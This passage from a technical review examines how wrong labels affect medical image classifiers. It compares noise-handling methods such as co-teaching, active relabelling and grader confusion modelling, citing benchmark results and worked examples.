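In the organ collection, accuracy on the clean class stayed fairly steady, and the network still recognised the left lung when every label on the other ten organs was wrong. In the tissue collection, accuracy on the clean class varied widely from run to run with no clear pattern, and when smooth muscle was the clean class, accuracy rose as the other labels got worse.

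Khanal and colleagues take this as evidence that noise spreads between classes that look alike. Their data fit that reading, but the rise for smooth muscle may have another cause. They measured the share of true smooth muscle images that the network recognised. A network that can no longer tell the other tissues apart may call more of them smooth muscle, which would raise this share while adding false alarms that are not counted in it. In a clinic, a network could similarly mistake poorly labelled diseases for one with perfect labels.

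### Pretrained networks

Many developers now take a network already trained on a large general collection of images, freeze its parameters and train only a small final part, called the head, on medical images. A small head has less capacity to memorise wrong labels.

*Architectural Robustness to Label Noise Using Variational Quantum Circuits* (Epa, Epa and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps. The frozen network is a vision transformer with about 86 million parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. Each of the two heads has about 6,400 trainable parameters and reduces the description of an image to eight numbers before classifying it. One head is conventional, and the other includes a small quantum circuit, simulated on an ordinary computer, whose output can change only gradually as those eight numbers change. With evenly spread errors, the accuracies on the nine-class tissue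 images were as follows.

| Wrong labels | Conventional head | Quantum head |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| 10% | 89.5% | 90.8% |
| 30% | 86.6% | 90.2% |
| 50% | 79.0% | 89.8% |

The tissue images are the most favourable case for the quantum head. On five other medical collections, the quantum head lost 6 to 11 points at 50% noise, and the conventional head lost 6 to 16.

Epa and colleagues then repeated the test with image-dependent errors, generated by the algorithm from the December 2025 benchmark. At 50% noise, the quantum head's accuracy on tissue images was 79.3%, more than ten points lower than with evenly spread errors. Using a frozen network therefore did not remove the gap between the two kinds of noise. Epa and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to errors on ambiguous images, but the algorithm they cite picks the images to mislabel at random. A better explanation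 is that the errors were concentrated on one plausible wrong class.

They also measured memorisation directly, which few studies do. They trained both heads for 60 passes, without early stopping, on 10,000 tissue images with half of the labels wrong, and recorded which labels they had changed.

| Measurement | Conventional head | Quantum head |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong training labels that the network reproduced | 7.4% | 7.0% |
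| Correct training labels that it reproduced | 92.5% | 92.0% |
| Test accuracy lost between the best pass and pass 60 | 6.5 points | 2.5 points |

A network that learned nothing from the wrong labels would match about 1% of them by accident, so both heads memorised a few. But the loss after the best pass is small compared with that of the benchmark's fully trained network, which fell by more than 41 points on tissue images with the same kind and rate of noise. The set-ups differ in other ways, including the size of the training set, but hardly enough to explain the gap. The eight-number bottleneck leaves the heads little capacity for memorising. When Epa and colleagues replaced all the labels with random ones, the heads reproduced only 39% and 36% of them, compared with 11% for guessing.

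This protects a network against scattered errors, which the network can fit only by memorising them. It protects less against errors that follow a visible pattern, because a small head can learn a simple wrong rule as easily as a simple right one.

Li and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Small-Loss*, also found that the type of label error matters for frozen networks. They tested three, including DINOv2, a general image model, and BiomedCLIP, which was trained on biomedical images and text. The ranking of noise-handling methods reversed between evenly spread and class-dependent errors. On skin lesions, where the largest class had 54 times as many images as the smallest, one method kept an overall accuracy of 68% under class-dependent errors but recognised no cases in three rare classes.

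### What each study varied and held fixed

None of the studies in the table compared random errors with the same number of errors concentrated on one recognisable kind of medical image. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker's work on mislabelled patient groups comes closer to that comparison.

| Study | What varied | What stayed fixed | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* | Whether errors went to all wrong classes or mainly to plausible ones | Images, network, noise rate | Best pass at 50% noise: 93.8% against 76.6%; no such gap after memorisation |
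| Islam and colleagues | Source of image-dependent errors | Everyday photographs; noise rates roughly matched | Similar accuracy up to about 20% noise, a few points lower near 50% |
| Gao and colleagues | Share of errors meant for atypical images | Images, network | 87.8%, 67.8% and 34.8% at 15%, 40% and 70% noise; no evenly spread arm |
| Hekler and colleagues | Labels from dermatologists or from biopsy | Images, network | 64.2% against 73.8% on biopsy labels; the network repeated shared mistakes |
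| Jang and colleagues | Share of labels reversed at random | Network, size of data set | AUC losses from 1% noise upwards in one set, but no repeated runs |
| Büttner and colleagues | Consistent or inconsistent errors in box size | Images, network | Consistent errors did more harm, and a test set with the same errors hid it |
| Khanal and colleagues | Share of wrong labels in all classes but one | Labels of the remaining class, tune labels | Clean class steady for distinct organs, erratic for similar tissues |
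| Epa and colleagues | Type of head, noise rate, type of noise | Frozen pretrained network | Quantum head at 50% noise: 89.8% evenly spread, 79.3% image-dependent |
| Li and Wang | Evenly spread or class-dependent errors | Frozen pretrained networks | Ranking of noise-handling methods reversed |

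## Which repairs work when wrong labels are concentrated

A developer who suspects wrong labels can discard them, ask someone to relabel the images, model the graders' habits, or pay for more readings of each image. Each repair relies on an assumption about where the errors lie, and concentrated errors can violate that assumption.

### Discarding labels with a large error

Most methods for discarding labels use the small-loss rule, in which the developer trains only on labels with small losses. The loss is the training error on a single image, such as the cross-entropy. Networks tend to fit wrong labels late, so a label with a large loss early in training is suspect.

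A network that selects its own training labels can reinforce its own mistakes. Co-teaching is meant to prevent this by training two networks with different starting weights. In each batch, each network picks the images with the smallest loss for the other to train on. The share of images they keep depends on the noise rate, which the developer has to know or guess.

Co-teaching can work very well. In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, half of the labels on the bowel tissue images were wrong, and most of the wrong labels were plausible classes. Co-teaching raised accuracy from 76.6% to 91.9% at the best pass, and from 56.5% to 86.5% in the last five passes. It recovered nearly all of the accuracy lost because errors went to plausible classes.

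In that experiment, the correct label was still the most common one among similar images. An idealised example shows what happens when it is not. A dataset has 2,000 images, 15% of them mislabelled, and a quarter of the images form a recognisable group, as before. The network has learned how common each label is among similar images, and the developer discards the 300 labels with the largest losses.

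| Wrong labels in the quarter | Wrong labels elsewhere | Wrong labels discarded | Correct labels discarded | Share wrong in the quarter afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 300 | 0 | 0% |
| 45% | 5% | 300 | 0 | 0% |
| 60% | 0% | 100 | 200 | 100% |

In the last row, the network has learned the wrong answer for the quarter, so the correct labels there have the larger loss (−ln 0.4, or 0.92, against 0.51 for the wrong ones). The rule discards all 200 correct labels there, leaving only wrong labels in the quarter, even though the overall noise rate falls from 15% to about 12%. The result in the middle row is also fragile, because the losses of wrong and correct labels in the quarter are close together (0.80 and 0.60), and in a real network they would often overlap.

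### How co-teaching lost two rare diagnoses

Correctly labelled images can also have large losses because their class is rare. The benchmark's skin-lesion collection has 7,008 training images in seven classes, one of them far larger than the rest. With 20% of the labels wrong, co-teaching reached 74.4% accuracy at its best pass, against 80.6% for ordinary training. Early in training, co-teaching had discarded every correctly labelled image of two rare classes, and it then recognised no cases of either.

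The correct labels in those two classes had larger losses than most of the wrong labels elsewhere. A network that has seen thousands of images of a common class and few of a rare one starts by predicting the common class for nearly every image, so a correct rare label has a high loss, just as a wrong label would. Ordinary training continues long enough for the network to learn the rare classes, which was possible here because about 80% of the images in each still had the right label at 20% noise.

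The table compares co-teaching with four other methods at their best pass. DivideMix and DISC keep the images they flag as probably mislabeled and train on the network's own predictions for them. SCE changes the error formula so that labels that strongly conflict with the network's prediction have less influence. VolMinNet estimates one set of confusion rates between classes for the whole data set and corrects for them.

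| Method | Tissue, 50% evenly spread | Tissue, 50% to plausible classes | Skin lesions, 20% to plausible classes | DRTiD, real errors | Kaggle DR+, real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.8% | 76.6% | 80.6% | 61.5% | 70.7% |
| Co-teaching | 92.8% | 91.9% | 74.4% | 48.2% | 62.9% |
| DivideMix | 95.3% | 92.3% | 75.0% | 53.6% | 67.4% |
| DISC | 93.8% | 86.8% | 80.4% | 48.2% | 55.2% |
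| SCE | 94.6% | 90.4% | 82.2% | 58.9% | 66.1% |
| VolMinNet | 93.0% | 77.2% | 72.7% | 59.5% | 61.6% |

On the two collections of fundus photographs with real label errors, none of the benchmark's ten methods beat the best pass of ordinary training. Co-teaching did about as well as ordinary training on the three mildest grades of retinopathy in DRTiD but failed completely on the two most severe grades, where patients most need treatment. SCE was more useful to a developer who doesn't stop training early. In the last five passes on DRTiD, it scored 56.0%, against 46.4% for ordinary training.

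Class rarity may not be the only reason co-teaching does poorly. In *Improving Medical Image Classification with Label Noise Using Dual-uncertainty Estimation*, Ju, Wang and colleagues (2021) classified skin lesions as benign or malignant, with only twice as many benign images as malignant ones. They used a network's training loss to choose which labels to make wrong. Co-teaching had a lower AUC than ordinary training at every noise rate, for example 0.788 against 0.807 with 20% of the labels wrong.

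### Choosing within each class

One remedy is to rank labels by loss within each class, as Hsu and colleagues did, so that a rare class cannot disappear even if its losses are very large.

The benchmark tested a related idea, a separate confidence threshold for each class. A version of DISC revised to use these thresholds raised best-pass accuracy on DRTiD from 48.2% to 62.6%, just above ordinary training. The revision also softened the labels early in training and changed the error formula, so the thresholds may not explain the whole gain. The published threshold formula also seems to be reversed, since it gives the most common class the value meant for the rarest.

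Ranking within classes does not help with a rare kind of image inside a common class, such as tilted discs among healthy eyes. Such images can have large losses for the same reason as a rare diagnosis, but they are not ranked separately. Ranking within classes also leaves the last row of the 2,000-image example unchanged. If the quarter has the same share of positives as the rest, its correct labels have the largest losses within both classes, so the rule still discards them.

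Ju and colleagues gave doubtful labels less weight instead of removing them. They ran each image through the network several times with random parts switched off, and reduced the label's weight when the averaged prediction was uncertain. With 40% of the labels wrong, their full method raised the AUC from 0.783 to 0.810. Much of that gain came from a standard loss function that emphasises hard images, which reached 0.801 without any selection of images. Adding selection to that loss function lowered the AUC to 0.788, which they attribute to discarding hard images with correct labels.

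### Relabelling suspect images

Relabelling is safer than discarding, because a reader can confirm a correct label that a network wrongly flags. In the last row of the 2,000-image example, if a developer sent the 500 images with the largest losses to reliable readers, the readers would first confirm the 200 correct labels and then correct all 300 errors.

Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2022), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, rank images so that readers get the clearest mistakes first. Their score is

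priority = cross-entropy of the recorded label − entropy of the prediction

The first term is the loss, as in the small-loss rule. The second measures how uncertain the network's prediction is, as an estimate of how hard the image is to read. Three invented X-rays, all with the recorded label "no pneumonia", show the effect.

| Network's probability of pneumonia | Cross-entropy | Entropy | Priority |
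|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3.00 | 0.20 | 2.80 |
| 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.15 |

Readers then take turns labeling the top-ranked image until one answer has a majority, counting the original label. A clear mistake takes two new readings to overturn, and a correct label takes one to confirm. Hard images can take many more, so the score ranks them lower.

Bernhardt and colleagues tested this on 26,684 chest X-rays, using labels from a panel of radiologists as the reference. The noisy labels came mostly from a program that reads written reports, and 12.6% were wrong. When a network with ordinary training ranked the images for re-reading, the share of correct labels reached 90% with a third of the readings that random selection needed. Since 87.4% were correct at the start, reaching 90% means fixing only about a fifth of the errors, and these are probably the easiest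 to find.

They left the entropy term out of this test because it had made little difference. They suggest this may be because there were only two classes. The arithmetic supports this explanation, since with two classes and one label per image, subtracting the entropy never changes the order of images on which the network's prediction conflicts with the label.

Two features of the test may make concentrated errors look easier to repair than they are. Bernhardt and colleagues created about 1,250 of the 3,350 wrong labels by randomly reversing labels within one group of findings. They also simulated the new readings. For a hard X-ray, each simulated reader independently had about a two-thirds chance of being right, so the test included no X-rays that most readers would get wrong.

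In a second experiment, Bernhardt and colleagues compared evenly spread errors with image-dependent ones, using everyday photographs with 40% of the labels wrong. They relabelled the top 10% of a 50,000-image evaluation set. Of the selected images, 97.5% had been mislabelled when errors were evenly spread and 86.8% when errors depended on the image. Both rates are far above the 40% that random selection would give.

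The same experiment shows why they recommend cleaning evaluation labels before training labels. Under image-dependent noise, a network with a true accuracy of 69.9% scored 45.9% on the noisy labels, while one with a true accuracy of 65.8% scored 46.5%. Relabelling 20% of the images put the better network ahead, at 55.9% against 55.3%. Under evenly spread noise, the better of the two networks scored higher even before relabelling.

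Bernhardt and colleagues acknowledge that a network may learn consistent errors and leave them undetected. They add that random selection can be better if most labels in the data set are wrong.

### A detector that follows each label through training

A network's predictions fluctuate from one pass to the next, so a single prediction can mislead. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore calculates the entropy of the prediction after each of the 150 passes and adds up the values, counting each as positive if the predicted class matches the label and negative if it does not. A wrong label tends to conflict with the prediction throughout, which gives a strongly negative total. A hard image with a correct label often starts negative and turns positive later, so its total ends up near the middle.

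To set the cut-off, they assign a random sample of images to an invented extra class, so those labels are certainly wrong. Any label whose total falls below the average total for this sample counts as suspect.

The table shows the results when wrong labels were more likely to be classes that a network tends to confuse with the true class. F1 combines the share of wrong labels found with the share of flagged labels that are wrong, and a perfect detector scores 100%. The last column shows the F1 from flagging every label.

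| Wrong labels | Skin lesions | Diabetic retinopathy | Prostate tissue | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47.8% | 46.6% | 73.2% | 18.2% |
| 30% | 67.3% | 62.8% | 81.9% | 46.2% |
| 50% | 79.9% | 73.0% | 81.9% | 66.7% |

The detector beat ten others at every noise rate. Its F1 scores rise with the noise rate partly because a flagged label is more likely to be wrong when wrong labels are common. For retinopathy at 50% noise, its F1 was only six points higher than flagging every label would give. At 10% noise, a more realistic rate, it was far better than flagging every label, but its F1 was below 50%, so it missed more than half of the wrong labels or more than half of the labels it flagged were correct.

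On skin lesions, F1 was three to eight points higher when the errors were evenly spread. On prostate tissue, the two kinds of noise gave almost the same results. In both experiments, every image of a class had the same chance of a wrong label, so neither experiment tests errors concentrated on one kind of image. A network that had learned such errors as a pattern would give the mislabeled images positive totals.

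Li and colleagues also tested their detector on real label errors in CheXpert, using the majority vote of five radiologists as the reference. It reached an F1 of 83.6%, compared with 80.3% for the next-best detector. A program had extracted these labels from reports, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method finds clinicians' own misreadings. The method also assumes that each image has one correct label, and they leave disagreement between annotators to future work.

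### Modelling the graders

Most projects record who graded each image but do not use this in training. Guan and colleagues gave their retinopathy network a separate output for each of 30 ophthalmologists who had graded at least 1,000 images, and one more for all the others together. The outputs share the rest of the network. Each grader's output learns only from the images that person labelled, so it learns to predict the grade that person would give.

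Each version of the network was trained on 126,522 images and tested on 3,547 with adjudicated labels, and the results were averaged over ten runs. A network trained on the graders' average opinion got the five-step grade wrong on 23.83% of test images. Giving the network a separate output for each grader and averaging those outputs lowered this to 21.86%, and learning a weight for each grader lowered it to 20.58%. For the decision to refer, the AUC rose only from 0.971 to 0.975. The simpler choice of training on all five grades, rather than only on "refer" or "do not refer", raised that AUC more, from 0.956 to 0.971.

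Guan and colleagues also let each grader's weight vary with the image, so that graders could count for less on the kinds of photograph they read badly. This version is best suited to concentrated errors, but it did slightly worse than fixed weights. The researchers suggest it might help where graders differ more in ability.

Another approach estimates each grader's confusion matrix, a table of how often that person gives each answer for each true class. For a referral decision, it contains the miss rate a and the false-alarm rate b. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, showed how to do this when every image has only one label. They train a network on all the labels and compare each grader's answers with its predictions to estimate the matrices. They then use the matrices to estimate how likely each possible true class is, retrain the network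 with those estimates, and repeat.

*Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion* (Tanno, Saeedi and colleagues, 2019) learns the matrices and the classifier together. The labels alone aren't enough to determine how much of the disagreement comes from the graders, so the method adds a penalty that favours matrices describing the least accurate graders who could still have produced the recorded labels. Tanno and colleagues prove that this finds the true matrices if the classifier fits the labels perfectly and, averaged over graders, the correct label for each class is common enough. With two classes, that last condition is again a + b < 1, with a and b averaged over graders, so one grader can have the two labels swapped as long as the average still meets it.

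In their test on everyday photographs, four simulated graders were right only 45% of the time on average, and one of them systematically confused the class names. With one label per image, ordinary training reached 36.0% accuracy, Khetan and colleagues' method 56.0% and the new method 77.7%. The gain is large, but the simulation satisfied the method's two main assumptions, that graders err independently and that their errors depend only on the true class.

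Suppose ten graders each miss a quarter of the referable eyes and never refer a healthy one. If each misses a random quarter, about 75% of the labels for every kind of referable eye are "refer", and the method can estimate the 25% miss rate. If they all miss the same quarter, such as eyes whose only sign is a small haemorrhage, every label on those eyes is "do not refer". The method then can't distinguish the labels from those of perfect graders, so it estimates a miss rate of zero.

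Tanno and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, noting that most disagreement arises in difficult cases. Their medical test, on ultrasound images of the heart, could not measure its effect well because the reference included only images on which the three most experienced sonographers agreed, which probably excluded many of the hardest ones. The benchmark's result for VolMinNet is consistent with this limitation. VolMinNet uses a single confusion matrix for the whole data set, and its accuracy on tissue images was 77.2% when the wrong class depended on the image, about the same as ordinary training.

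Ju and colleagues found no advantage in estimating graders' confusion matrices for prostate tissue that six pathologists had graded. The network trained this way had a classification F1 of 81.1%, compared with 81.9% for one trained on majority votes. Estimating the matrices is more attractive when each image has a single label, because a majority vote is impossible.

### Buying more readings

A project with money for 30,000 readings could have 30,000 images graded once or 10,000 graded three times. If a share r of labels is wrong, each label is worth roughly (1 − 2r)² of a correct one, by the same rule used earlier to work out how many more training images wrong labels require. The table applies this rule to the two sets used earlier to test majority voting, one with a 10% error rate on every image and one with 2.5% on the easy images and 40% on the hard fifth. When an image is graded three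 times, its label is again the majority vote of independent graders.

| Plan | Evenly spread errors | Mixed set, easy images | Mixed set, hard images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 images, one reading each | 19,200 | 21,700 | 240 |
| 10,000 images, three readings each | 8,900 | 7,900 | 175 |
| 21,400 images, one reading each and two more for every hard image | – | 15,500 | 375 |

The entries are equivalent numbers of correct labels. When errors are evenly spread, grading more images once yields more than twice as many as grading fewer images more than once. It also yields more on the mixed set, but only slightly more for the hard images, where both plans yield very little. Directing extra readings to the hard images raises their yield by more than half. This lowers the yield from easy images, but probably by an amount the project can accept.

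The third plan requires a way to recognise hard images before buying the extra readings. It also makes sense only if hard images are scarce. Otherwise, the project would do better to collect more of them and grade each one once, since the same 12,900 readings would then be worth about 510 correct labels.

None of the plans helps with images that most graders misread, because a majority vote on them is wrong more often than a single reading. The money would be better spent labeling fewer of these images by another method, such as discussion among specialists or a full eye examination.

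Khetan and colleagues conclude from theory and experiments that one label for each of many images is better than several labels for fewer images, when unlabelled images cost almost nothing and graders are good enough. This agrees with the first column. They assume that a grader's error rate does not depend on the image, so their result does not cover the hard images in the table. They also cite earlier work in which repeated labelling was worthwhile when graders were poor or when images were expensive relative to labels.

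Studies with medical images give mixed results on whether labeling each image more than once helps. *Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?* (2023) compared repeated and single labels for marking findings on chest X-rays and concluded that repeats often bring no significant advantage but can help when the budget is tight. In *GastroHUN an Endoscopy Dataset of Complete Systematic Screening Protocol for the Stomach*, a network trained only on images that gastroenterology fellows labeled the same way had an F1 of 87.1%, compared with 84.8% for the best network trained on one annotator's labels. The network trained on agreed labels used fewer images, but not necessarily fewer readings, because the fellows also had to read the images they disagreed on.

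Ju and colleagues trained networks on one pathologist's labels at a time. The pathologist who agreed least with the majority (kappa 0.52) labelled 6,506 patches of prostate tissue, and another with a kappa of 0.79 labelled 2,060. The networks trained on these two sets of labels did about equally well, so better labels made up for having a third as many. However, the pathologists did not all label the same tissue, which may explain part of the result.

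*Learning from multiple readings for axial spondyloarthritis classification of the sacroiliac joints* found that networks did worse when trained and tested on individual readers' scores than on a consensus of several readings of the same MRI scans. Because the test labels also changed, the lower result could come from noisier test labels rather than a worse network.
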